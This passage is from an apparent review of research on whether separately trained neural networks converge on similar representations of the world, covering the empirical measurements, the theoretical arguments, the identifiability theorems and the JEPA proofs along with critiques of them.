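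Koepke and colleagues repeated their test with the video model VideoMAEv2 on 100,000 video clips, and with the audio model Dasheng on 100,000 sound recordings. In both cases, agreement with a language model fell as the collection grew if k stayed fixed, but remained stable if k grew too. Better language models agreed slightly more with the video model but no more with the audio model. The captions for the recordings were very short, which may have hidden a trend.

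The evidence for agreement with text is weaker for 3D shapes. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hadgi and colleagues, who found that models trained only on shapes matched language models poorly unless the researchers carefully selected which part of each representation to compare.

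## Why better models would become more alike

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to become more alike as they improve. Each concerns a different part of ordinary training, which searches a set F of possible networks for the one that minimises

(average of L(f, x) over the training data) + R(f).

L(f, x) is the error of network f on example x, and R(f) is a penalty for complexity. More data and tasks add terms to the average. Larger models enlarge F. The penalty and any biases built into the training procedure determine which network is chosen from those that fit the data equally well.

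If these arguments work, they explain why models' representations would become more similar, but they don't establish whether the shared representation is accurate. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) treats accuracy as a separate hypothesis.

### More tasks leave fewer representations

Huh and colleagues predict that models that solve more tasks should end up more alike, because fewer representations are good enough for all of those tasks. A representation that is good enough for ten tasks is also good enough for any nine of them, so adding a task can only rule representations out. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis and credit the idea to Cao and Yamins, whose "contravariance principle" holds that a hard goal has fewer solutions than an easy one. Huh and colleagues also count every training example as a constraint, and they regard predicting the next word of any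 text as many tasks in one.

It's hard to dispute that the set of solutions shrinks, but a smaller set can be more varied. Suppose ten representations can do a task, nine of them nearly identical and one very different. Of the 45 possible pairs, 36 (80%) are alike. If a new task rules out eight of the nine similar representations, the two that remain have little in common.

Some differences also remain however many tasks a model is trained on. The stretched vectors in the first section have different neighbours from the originals, yet a linear layer can get the same answers from both. If each task has its own linear layer on top of the shared representation, only something other than the tasks, such as a preference for small weights, can rule out the stretched version.

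The principle also assumes a network of fixed size, as Yamins and Nayebi note in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). Developers usually enlarge models and training data together, and a larger network has more ways to do a given task. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of the principle for networks without redundant neurons. They suspect that real networks use a sizable fraction of their neurons, since larger language models keep getting better at prediction, but they leave measuring this to future work. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Harder tasks made the activity of networks trained from different random seeds more similar, even though their weights differed more.

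Ordinary image models can be good at a broad task without being similar. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Many pairs of models were both accurate and dissimilar on ImageNet, but no pairs were on datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more cues, such as the background, so more strategies succeed. The number of classes or tasks may therefore matter less than the number of different cues models can use.

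None of this covers networks trained on different tasks, which is the case that matters most for the platonic hypothesis. If one network is trained on tasks 1 to 3 and another on tasks 4 to 6, neither set of solutions has to contain the other. The networks would converge only if all six tasks depended on the same facts.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested this with transformers trained on questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data contained only arbitrary city codes and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are, with no map. Networks trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities very differently depending on the kind. For example, distance questions produced thread-like shapes, while compass questions produced fragments. Even a new random seed could change the arrangement a lot.

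Networks trained on two or three kinds of question were much more alike than networks trained on one. This was true even of networks with no kind of question in common, whose average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. Networks trained on a single kind also reached high accuracy, so better performance doesn't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that task variety can produce convergence, but the conditions favoured it. All the networks had the same architecture and used the same city codes, and every question depended on the same two coordinates per city. In those layers, adding a third kind of question made little further difference.

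A network that does many tasks may not use one representation for all of them. Park trained a network on all seven kinds of question, then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Further training on angle questions about the new cities improved the network's answers to every other kind of question about them, but training on distance questions helped only with distance. Park suspects that either the network's representation was fractured, like that of the skull network, or gradient descent failed to update it properly.

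### Larger models and a shared optimum

The second argument, the capacity hypothesis, assumes that there is a best representation for the usual training objectives. Small networks can't express it, so they learn different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to it, and therefore to one another, if they have enough data and training works well.

However, the error L depends only on a network's outputs, so different representations may produce the same best answers, just as two very different networks could draw the same skull. Larger networks also have more neurons that can duplicate others or hold irrelevant numbers. The condition about data matters too, since Nguyen and colleagues found that networks too large for their training data had long runs of layers whose representations differed from seed to seed.

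Different objectives may also have different optima. A network that fills in missing parts of a picture has to represent which way a dog is facing, which a classifier can ignore. Huh and colleagues accept this and expect convergence across objectives only when the optima are similar. In Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 vision models, a model's visual task affected how widely its dimensions were shared with other models, but its size had no detectable effect.

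Two networks that process different modalities can share an optimum only to the extent that their inputs contain the same relevant information. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) studied this with artificial examples in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*. Each example had two inputs, like a picture and its caption, with some features in common and others found in only one of them. The label depended on a fixed number of features, and the team varied how many of these were unshared. They also transformed the second input with a reversible nonlinear function to imitate the difference between pixels and words. They then trained a one-layer network on the first input and networks of one to ten layers on the second, and compared their representations using CKA.

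When the label depended mostly on shared features, deeper networks were more similar to the one-layer network, as the capacity hypothesis predicts. As the label depended more on unshared features, the highest CKA fell and extra depth no longer reliably raised it. Depth still improved accuracy in every condition, so greater capacity can make networks better without making them more alike.

The same contrast appeared in real recordings. One dataset paired images of digits with spoken digits, either of which is enough to identify the digit. The correlation between a network's accuracy and its similarity to the network for the other modality was at least 0.94. For videos labelled for emotion, sentiment, humour or sarcasm, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53.

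Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also repeated the comparison of vision and language models after deleting characters from the captions and replacing pixels with noise. Better language models agreed more with DINOv2 when 5% of the data was altered, but this correlation disappeared at 25%. This test is harder to interpret, because misspelt captions not only contain less information but also differ from most of the models' training data.

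Huh and colleagues had allowed for a limit on similarity when two inputs share only some of their information. This limit makes the capacity hypothesis more plausible, but the hypothesis then predicts only that larger models approach a level of similarity that may be low.

### A preference for simple solutions

The third argument, the simplicity bias hypothesis, addresses the concern that larger networks could diverge because they can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are biased toward simple fits and that this bias gets stronger with size. The bias comes partly from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, but training produces some of it even without a penalty.

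Such a preference can remove differences between networks that the task allows. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by 6 using two weights in a row. It could use 1 and 6, whose squares add up to 37, or 2 and 3, whose squares add up to 13. The smallest possible sum is 12, when both weights equal √6, or about 2.45. Weight decay would therefore lead every network of this design to stretch the number by the same amount in its middle layer.

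A network with three weights in a row has a different simplest solution, in which each weight is about 1.82. Suppose both networks also pass on a second number unchanged, using weights of 1. The two-step network's middle layer stretches the first number 2.45 times as much as the second. In the three-step network, the ratio is 1.82 after the first step and 3.30 after the second. Neither of the three-step network's middle layers matches the two-step network's middle layer, although both networks compute the same function in the simplest way their design allows.

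Architecture can also change which method a network learns, as the strength of attention did for the clock and pizza networks. Networks with the same architecture can learn different solutions, as Chughtai and colleagues' networks did. And gradient descent can fail to find a simple solution, as it did with the symmetrical skull.

These networks are all small, so they can't refute a claim about large ones. The argument would also be stronger if every developer used the same architecture, because the same solutions would be simple for every network. But some of the networks' agreement would then come from the architecture rather than from the world.

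### Shared data and shared habits

Most large language models are transformers trained to predict text from the web, which may be why their representations are similar. Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. Either could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

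Training data raises a similar problem. Huh and colleagues argue that a model with enough data will capture the statistics of both its dataset and reality. But more web data is mainly a better sample of the web, which contains what people chose to photograph and write about.

Training on the same data can't explain the agreement between vision and language models, because DINOv2 learned from images without captions and the language models learned from text. However, people took the photographs and wrote the text, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things.

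Studies of existing models can only partly separate these causes. Ciernik and colleagues calculated CKA for every pair of their 64 models on each dataset, and found that the pairs' similarities on one dataset correlated with those on another at 0.76 on average. The pattern of similarities was most stable across datasets for models trained without labels and least stable for those trained on labelled images. Models trained to match images with text were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture.

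However, the effect of the training objective is hard to separate from the effect of the data. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet. Every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, learned from labels.

Bangachev and colleagues used regression to predict agreement between all 435 pairs of 30 representations from several properties of the models at once. Agreement was higher when both models were trained on a lot of data, when both were recent and when both processed text. Bangachev and colleagues see the effect of release year as a sign that better models are closer to a common truth. But recent models may also share more design choices, which could explain the effect too.

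Their finding that models agree less about rare words is more informative. Between language models and text embedding models, agreement fell as words became rarer, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Sampling error follows the same rule, so an estimate from a hundredth as many examples has ten times the error. The pattern remained when they used only words that every model treats as a single token, or only words of one grammatical class. This suggests that the models are making noisy estimates of the same thing, though that thing could be how English speakers use a word rather than what the word refers to.

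In Bangachev and colleagues' account of what the models share, each input has a small set of attributes, and its representation is approximately

Σₐ (weight of attribute a) × (direction for attribute a) + noise.

The set of attributes depends only on the input, while the weights and directions also depend on the model. Two models can therefore both represent two animals as sharing many attributes, and make them neighbours, but place them at different distances from each other.

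In support of this, the team found that MAE, a vision model that had agreed unusually poorly with others, agreed with them much better when the comparison used sparse features. Subtracting each model's average vector also increased agreement for every pair of models. The explanation is a reasonable account of what the models share, but it doesn't establish whether the attributes come from the world or from human categories.

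Training on human judgements can make models more alike. Mahner and colleagues compared nine vision models with versions trained further to match human judgements of similarity. This training raised the universality of the models' dimensions in eight of the nine, from an average of 0.203 to 0.258. The reason may be that people and models represent the same real differences between objects, or that the other models had already learned human preferences from photographs and labels.

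Agreement also depends on the test inputs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) ranked images by how much vision models disagreed about them. Choosing the images with the least disagreement raised the vision models' agreement with language models, in some cases almost doubling it. The researchers haven't yet identified what these images have in common. Shared training data would be a natural explanation for the higher agreement if the images are typical web photographs, but not if they just show one object clearly.

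For language models, Wu and Khosla found an average RSA of 0.48 on a varied set of sentences and 0.50 on sentences with the same meaning, but only 0.33 on sentences with the same grammatical form and different content. Test inputs can affect trends as well as scores, since Herbst and colleagues found a clear link between capability and agreement only with informative captions. Researchers who use one test set may therefore mistake a property of the inputs for an effect of training.

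### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could start with Park's cities. They could train networks with different architectures on the same map and give no two networks the same kind of question. They could also train networks with the same architecture and questions on two maps, one of which has the cities' positions shuffled.

| Networks compared | Similarity if the world is the cause | Similarity if common methods are the cause |
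|---|---|---|
| Same map, different architectures and questions | High | Low |
| Different maps, same architecture and questions | Low | High |

Intermediate results would show roughly how much each cause contributes.

For large models, the equivalent would be to train on data with no common source. One model could learn from books, and another from uncaptioned footage from automatic cameras that nobody aimed. The models should also have different architectures and objectives, and the test scenes should come from neither source. Researchers would need several sizes of each model to detect a trend. For comparison, they would also need pairs of models with a common data source and similar performance.

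The models trained separately on different languages, which a rotation could align, are a step in this direction. But people wrote all of the training texts, which often cover the same subjects across languages.

If similarity still rose with model size when the models were trained on separate sources, shared data would be a poor explanation. If it didn't rise, the result would be harder to interpret, because books and camera footage record different parts of the world. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' results suggest that two models can improve without becoming more alike when much of the information they need is unshared.

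## What has been proved about when networks must agree

The arguments in the previous section make convergence plausible. A few theorems go further and give conditions under which two networks must end up with the same representation. Most of them concern identifiability. A model is identifiable if its outputs determine what is inside it. For example, a model of a coin whose only parameter is the probability of heads is identifiable. If the model instead has two parameters, a and b, and the probability of heads is a × b, it is no longer identifiable, because 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 1 both give 0.4.

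Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that neural networks almost always fail this strict test, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the outputs. The useful question is whether the outputs, or the training objective, determine the representation up to a stated class of changes, such as rotations or invertible linear maps.

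### A learner that measures co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues proved convergence for an imaginary world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each modality records the events in its own way, and the recording is one-to-one, so an event always produces the same record and different events produce different records.

The learner is contrastive. It sees pairs of records and has to tell positive pairs, which come from nearby times, from negative pairs, which combine two records picked at random. Its score for a pair is the dot product of the two records' vectors. The proof has four steps:

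1. For each pair (a, b), the loss is smallest when the score equals the logarithm of the true odds that the pair is positive.
2. Let p be the fraction of training pairs that are positive, P(a, b) the share of positive pairs that consist of a and b, and P(a) the share of records that are a. The pair (a, b) then turns up as a positive with probability p·P(a, b), and as a negative with probability (1 − p)·P(a)·P(b).
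3. The best possible score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two:

   f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + log[p / (1 − p)].

4. One-to-one recording leaves all of these probabilities unchanged, so they are the same for images as for text. Both learners therefore arrive at the same kernel.

The first term in step 3 is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair.

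Suppose the world contains only waves, sand and traffic. Waves and sand each make up a quarter of the events, and traffic makes up half. Two thirds of the training pairs are positive, so the second term is 1 if we use base-2 logarithms.

| Pair, in this order | Share of positive pairs | Share expected by chance | Mutual information | Score from photographs | Score from captions that call both waves and sand "beach" |
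|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, waves | 2/16 | 1/16 | 1 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Waves, sand | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Waves, traffic | 1/16 | 2/16 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic, traffic | 6/16 | 4/16 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Sand has the same values as waves. The vectors (1.41, 0, 0) for waves, (0.71, 1.22, 0) for sand and (0, 0, 1.26) for traffic produce the photograph scores. Waves and sand are therefore 60° apart, and traffic is perpendicular to both.

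The last column shows why the recording has to be one-to-one. If captions use "beach" for both waves and sand, the text distinguishes only two kinds of event, and the text learner gives waves and sand the same vector. More data or a larger network won't separate them, because the captions don't record the difference. The proof also fails when one event can produce many different records, such as photographs taken from different angles.

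Another gap is that some tables of scores can't come from dot products. Huh and colleagues rule this out by requiring every event to co-occur with itself much more than chance predicts. The required excess grows exponentially with the number of events, unless the other entries in the table move closer together. They call the condition somewhat strict and expect it can be relaxed. It is stricter than necessary in the example above, where it would require a ratio of at least 4 and the actual ratios are 1.5 and 2.

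The result also assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and the same definition of "nearby" in both modalities. It applies to contrastive learners, and most language models are not trained contrastively.

### Networks with the same outputs

Roeder and colleagues proved a theorem that does cover language models, along with most classifiers. These models compute a final vector f(x) for the input x, hold a vector g(y) for every possible answer y, and give each answer the probability

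p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the answers y′. The theorem concerns two such models whose final layers have the same width, M. If they give every answer the same probability for every input, an invertible linear map carries one model's final vectors onto the other's.

The proof is short. Suppose that after some text both models make "Paris" eight times as likely as "London". When we divide one probability by the other, the sums in the denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm leaves

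(g(Paris) − g(London))·f(x) = log 8

in both models. This is one linear equation for the vector f(x). With M such equations from M pairs of answers, we can solve for the whole vector. If L and L′ are the matrices whose columns are the differences between answer vectors in the two models, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Inverting L′ᵀ gives f′(x) as a fixed matrix times f(x), with the same matrix for every input.

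The last step works only if the M differences are linearly independent in both models, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 easily meets this minimum, with about 50,000 tokens and a representation size on the order of thousands. A classifier with ten classes meets it only if its final layer has nine neurons or fewer, and most have far more.

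The conclusion is weaker than the platonic hypothesis in two ways. It allows stretching, which can change an input's nearest neighbours, as in the first section's example. It also covers only the final layer, and nobody has a comparable theorem for earlier layers.

The assumption of equal outputs is also very strong. Two models would satisfy it if both learned the true probabilities perfectly, but trained models only come close. In experiments by Roeder and colleagues, representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and more training.

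### Networks with nearly the same outputs

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have nearly equal outputs, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without having nearly matching representations. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the answers, weighted by p, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each answer. It is the usual measure because standard training minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model.

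Nielsen and colleagues start with a model that places the inputs for each label in a cluster around that label's vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, so labels that were neighbours may be far apart. Lengthening all the label vectors makes both models more confident in the same answers, so their outputs become nearly identical. The clusters stay where they are, and no linear map carries one arrangement onto the other. Increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the representations stayed at 0.001 or less.

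This is possible because the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the logarithms of *all* the probabilities, including tiny ones that hardly affect the KL divergence. Suppose two models are both almost certain that a photograph shows a dog, but one gives "truck" a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the other 10⁻⁹. That adds only about 0.0001 to the divergence. But it changes the difference between the log-probabilities of "dog" and "truck" by about 9.2, which can give the photograph a very different representation.

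Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the final layer. The truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters in one network, and between the car and horse clusters in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55.

This shows that equally good networks can differ, but it isn't a real example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs was about 1.1, larger than for the least similar pair in the artificial test. A layer with only two neurons also forces the clusters into a plane, where their order around the circle matters more than in a wide layer.

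Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between outputs, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary across inputs and answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of neurons and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. With 1,000 neurons, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. The outputs of the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be informative even with two neurons. On small artificial tasks, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations, so large networks may avoid the problem in practice, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

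### Linear networks and the noise in training

The theorems described so far concern a model's outputs or the loss it minimises. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, instead derive agreement from gradient descent's tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one trained matrix after another, with no nonlinear steps.

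Their two networks can have different widths and depths. Each has its own fixed, invertible matrices before and after the trained layers, which stand in for the rest of its architecture. Each also receives the data through its own invertible matrix, which stands in for its modality. Both have to learn the same target, a linear function of the underlying data plus random noise. Ziyin and Chuang prove that every trained layer of one network then has the same kernel as every trained layer of the other, apart from overall scale:

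1. Minimising the error fixes only the product of the weight matrices, so a layer can stretch its vectors in any way that the next layer undoes. Almost all of the minimum-error solutions therefore disagree with one another.
2. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the weights in steps of finite size, using a few examples at a time. Earlier work showed that this is approximately the same as adding a small penalty on the squared size of the gradient for each example. Ziyin and Chuang look for the minimum-error solution with the smallest penalty.
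3. Enlarging one layer and shrinking the next makes the first layer's gradients smaller and the second layer's larger. The penalty is smallest at one particular balance, which fixes the kernel and leaves only a rotation free.
4. At the minimum, the only remaining error is the noise, which doesn't depend on the input. The fixed matrices and the modality then drop out of the equations for the balance, so every layer of both networks has the same solution.

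Suppose two two-layer networks must output two numbers, x and y, which vary equally and carry equal noise. Network A receives (x, y) and network B receives (4x, y). Under the SGD penalty, each network's middle layer holds a rotated and scaled copy of (x, y). With weight decay instead, network A's middle layer holds (x, y) and network B's holds (2x, y), up to rotation. Huh and colleagues expected weight decay, among other pressures, to make networks more alike, but in this example it makes their representations differ.

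Ziyin and Chuang list several other conditions under which the result fails. With infinitely small training steps, the solution depends on the starting weights. Agreement also fails if the noise depends on the input, if one network receives extra information that affects the labels, or if the two networks predict differently transformed versions of the labels.

The last exception seems the most serious for the platonic hypothesis, because an image model and a language model don't predict the same labels. The theorem also implies that all the trained layers within a network are alike, since the middle layers do little meaningful computation. Wolfram and Schein's comparison of layers showed that this isn't true of real language models. The theorem shows that training noise alone can produce agreement, without more tasks or larger networks, but the agreement in real networks may have a different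 cause.

### Encoders trained on matching pairs

In October 2026, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which researchers do train on images and text, in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. Like a contrastive learner, a JEPA learns to give the two members of a positive pair similar vectors. In place of negative pairs, it uses a second term in the loss to avoid giving every input the same vector.

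The theorem has four assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and each modality records them one-to-one.
- The positive pairs connect the same states, equally often, in every modality.
- Rotating all the vectors leaves the loss unchanged.
- The best solution is unique up to rotation.

If we replace every photograph and caption with the state it records, the image encoder and the text encoder have the same training problem. Any two best solutions to that problem differ by a rotation, so the encoders do too.

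Most of the difficulty is in the fourth assumption. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for a version of the loss that requires the vectors' coordinates to be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. This requirement is called whitening. In the world of waves, sand and traffic, for example, an encoder could give each event a single number. With the positive pairs from the table above, the loss is the average squared difference between the two numbers in a pair.

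| Numbers for waves, sand and traffic | What they separate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | Beach from traffic | 1 |
| 1.41, −1.41, 0 | Waves from sand | 1.5 |

Both rows satisfy the whitening requirement. The first has the lower loss because only a quarter of the positive pairs combine a beach event with traffic. The only other choice that does as well is the same numbers with their signs reversed, so both encoders have to separate beach from traffic.

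In general, the best k coordinates are the k leading eigenvectors of a suitably scaled table of positive pairs. They are unique up to rotation if the k-th eigenvalue is larger than the next one. If the two modalities have somewhat different tables, a second theorem bounds the mismatch between the encoders by the difference between the tables divided by the gap between these two eigenvalues, so for a given difference, a larger gap guarantees closer agreement.

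Balestriero and LeCun then allow each state to have many records, which differ in details specific to one modality, such as the wording of a caption. Two people's descriptions of a scene share only the scene, but two copies of one caption with different words masked also share its wording. An encoder trained on the masked copies may therefore use some of its dimensions for wording, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in a photograph.

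They argue that next-token prediction has the same weakness, because it pairs a passage with its continuation, which has the same author and style. They present this as a prediction to test, since their proof for masked copies doesn't cover ordinary language models. Next-token training also determines a representation at best up to an invertible linear map, rather than up to a rotation, as in the theorem by Roeder and colleagues.

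### How much the choice of pairs matters

For each web image, the main experiments used the original description and two captions written by an image-captioning model. One text encoder learned to give similar vectors to texts for the same image, another learned from two masked copies of a single text, and a third learned to predict the next token. The table shows each encoder's agreement with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs that Huh and colleagues used.

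| Text model | Training data | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| 109M parameters, several texts per image | 21.6 million samples | 0.109 |
| 109M parameters, next-token prediction | 900 million samples | 0.111 |
| 109M parameters, masked copies of one text | 900 million samples | 0.088 |
| 109M parameters, several texts per image | 900 million samples | 0.184 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15–18 trillion tokens | 0.151 |
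| Qwen2.5-72B | 15–18 trillion tokens | 0.154 |

The claim that matching pairs need 42 times fewer samples comes from the first two rows. However, each of those samples contains three texts, so the saving in tokens is 14-fold. Balestriero and LeCun also scored only the final version of the next-token model, which may have reached 0.111 earlier in training. A fairer comparison used the same number of samples for both methods and a smaller encoder, with 33 million parameters. Matching pairs still scored higher, at 0.108 against 0.071.

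The win over Qwen2.5-72B calls for more caution. The captioning model saw the images through CLIP, so its captions carry information from a model trained on images and text together. When the team replaced these captions with paraphrases written by a text-only model, the 33-million-parameter encoder's score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The 0.184 is also an average of three training runs with different random seeds. A fourth run, with a stronger anti-collapse term, reached only 0.121. The average of all four runs is 0.168, which is still above Qwen's score.

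The comparisons between training methods are more convincing because they used identical texts. On a set of photographs with five human captions each, the neighbour score with a separately trained image encoder was 0.062 for a model trained to match captions and 0.042 for one trained on next-token prediction. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same image in a row raised its score only to 0.043. The benefit therefore comes from training the encoder to give the captions similar vectors, not just from showing it both captions.

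A test on video varied the training pairs for both the image encoder and the text encoder. Their agreement score was 0.067 when the image encoder learned from different frames of a clip and the text encoder from different captions, 0.059 when only the text encoder had such pairs, 0.043 when only the image encoder did, and 0.039 when neither did. DINOv2, which learned from crops of single photographs, agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132). This supports the idea that two models agree when their training pairs agree, even if other pairs would be better for matching text.

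There is also some evidence that the relation is close to a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun fitted maps from images to text on 30,000 photographs from Flickr. They then used the maps to caption images from a different collection, COCO, and scored the captions by their overlap with human ones.

| Map | Score on Flickr | Score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Any linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
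| Small neural network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

The rotation carried over best to new images, as we would expect if the spaces differ mainly by a rotation. But a rotation also has less freedom to overfit, which could explain part of its advantage.

Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of these experiments satisfies the theorem's assumptions exactly. If the experiments did, the neighbour score would be 1, but the best encoder shares fewer than two of ten neighbours with DINOv2.

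### When the best solution is far from unique

Li (2026) argues in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the uniqueness the theorem assumes fails for the most natural kind of matching pair, in which both members show the same event. In the example, both rows of numbers satisfied whitening, and the first had a lower loss only because some positive pairs joined waves to sand. If every pair shows a single event, each encoder gives both members the same number, so the loss is zero for both rows. An image encoder could then separate beach from traffic while a text encoder separates waves from sand, and both would have zero loss even though their outputs were uncorrelated.

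The same happens in larger worlds. With 60 states and 8 coordinates, the perfect solutions form a family with 8 × 59 − 36 = 436 dimensions, but rotating a single solution produces only 28. When there are more than twice as many states as coordinates, two perfect encoders can have nothing in common. The only exception to this freedom is an encoder with one coordinate fewer than there are states. It can represent every distinction between states, so its perfect solutions differ only by rotation.

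How damaging this is depends on what counts as a matching pair. Balestriero and LeCun's introduction describes a pair as two observations of one scene, such as two captions of a photograph. If a scene is a state, the fourth assumption can't hold outside that exception, and the theorem applies to nothing. Their formal statement also allows pairs that connect different but related states, as in the table for waves, sand and traffic. With such pairs, the theorem is correct, but it requires a gap between eigenvalues that the experiments don't establish.

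Li concludes that the theorem doesn't explain the experiments under either reading, partly because captions omit much of the scene and so aren't one-to-one records. That seems right, but the missing detail may also help to restore uniqueness. The caption "a dog outdoors" fits both a beach and a park, so it links scenes that the pairs never join. Li proves that when records are ambiguous in this way, same-state pairs can determine the best solution up to rotation, again provided there is a gap between eigenvalues. But photographs and captions are ambiguous in different ways, so their encoders would have different best solutions and could agree only approximately.

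The objection does not affect one of Balestriero and LeCun's main results, which gives a minimum disagreement between two encoders based on how much of their variation comes from the scene. This result can show that two encoders must disagree, but not that they agree. The experiments are still evidence that the choice of pairs matters, although Li also questions the 42-fold saving because it relies on a single next-token checkpoint and on different definitions of a sample.

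Another problem is that the experiments didn't use exact whitening. They instead used a loss that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Balestriero and LeCun assumed, but did not prove, that this loss has a unique best solution. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructs worlds where this assumption fails.

The simplest has two scenes with two possible records each. An encoder that responds only to the scene can output just two values, which fit a bell curve poorly. Giving the records four different values fits the curve better and lowers the total loss from at least 0.418 to 0.369, even though the two records of each scene no longer match. Every best solution therefore separates the records of at least one scene. Swapping the two values for that scene gives another best solution, which no rotation or reflection can turn into the first.

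Xu's second world has 513 scenes and 512 coordinates, and combines exact whitening with the Gaussian term. An encoder that ignored the scene had a loss of 1.27, compared with 2.18 for one that responded only to the scene. This world is rather contrived, since two scenes account for half the data. With millions of varied scenes, the scenes alone might be enough to form a bell curve, and the encoder would gain less from keeping irrelevant details. Xu proves only that such details account for more than 0.015% of the variation in the best solution, so the actual effect could be small.

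Training for agreement can make a model worse at prediction if the modalities don't share everything the task requires. In another of Xu's tests, the next token depended on both the scene and the way it was recorded. A whitened JEPA matched the scene more closely than a next-token model did, but a simple classifier predicted the token much worse from the JEPA's representation (a loss of 0.67, against 0.39 for the next-token model's). When the token depended only on the scene, the classifier did slightly better with the JEPA's representation.

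## Whether agreement shows that networks model the world

In the imaginary world for which Huh and colleagues proved their theorem, "reality" has a clear meaning. It is the sequence of events that the photographs and the captions both record. Getting from agreement between real networks to a claim about reality takes an argument with several steps:

1. Separately trained networks represent inputs in similar ways, and better networks do so more.
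2. The best explanation is that they are all representing the same object.
3. That object is the reality that produced their data.

The measurements described so far bear mostly on the first step. Networks could become more alike while agreeing on something false.

### Whether the networks are independent

Two networks that agree are more likely to be right if their errors are independent, just as two witnesses who give the same account of a car crash are more credible if they didn't both get it from the same person. Suppose each network has a 70% chance of grouping some objects correctly, and otherwise lands on one of ten wrong groupings at random. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right grouping 49% of the time and on the same wrong one 0.9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 / 10), so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. But if their errors come from a common source, so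 that both always make the same ones, their agreement adds no evidence and the chance that they are right stays at 70%.

Real networks fall somewhere in between. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that the networks in these studies have much more in common than their designs suggest. People took the photographs, mostly of human surroundings, and named the categories. Even the methods that use no labels remain in use because they produce representations that are useful for human purposes. Given these shared influences and the overlap in training data, the 204 pairs of models are far from independent, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than that number suggests.

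Agreement between an image model and a text model is stronger evidence that networks model the world than agreement between two image models, because a quirk of pixels or spelling can't explain it. However, people's choices about what to photograph and write about can.

### Whether the common object is the world

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* attributes the agreement to patterns that models learn from what people write and photograph. For example, mountains, trails and tents occur together in the world, so people experience them together, and then write about them and photograph them together. A realist could accept all of this. The dispute is over whether the shared representations are of the world itself or of the world as people experience and record it.

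Dragons are a hard case for the realist. The English word "dragon" has a vector close to those of "serpent" and "monster", the Portuguese word has similar neighbours, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Dragons don't exist, so this part of the shared structure must come from what people write and draw. The realist can answer that people really do tell dragon stories, and that a model of how they tell them is accurate about people, but "reality" then includes everything anyone has made up.

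Some of the paper's other objections don't seem to apply to what Huh and colleagues claimed. One is that the same bowl of water can feel hot to one hand and cold to the other, so words for felt temperature don't describe anything fundamental. But Huh and colleagues wrote of a statistical model of the underlying reality, which need not be a model of anything fundamental.

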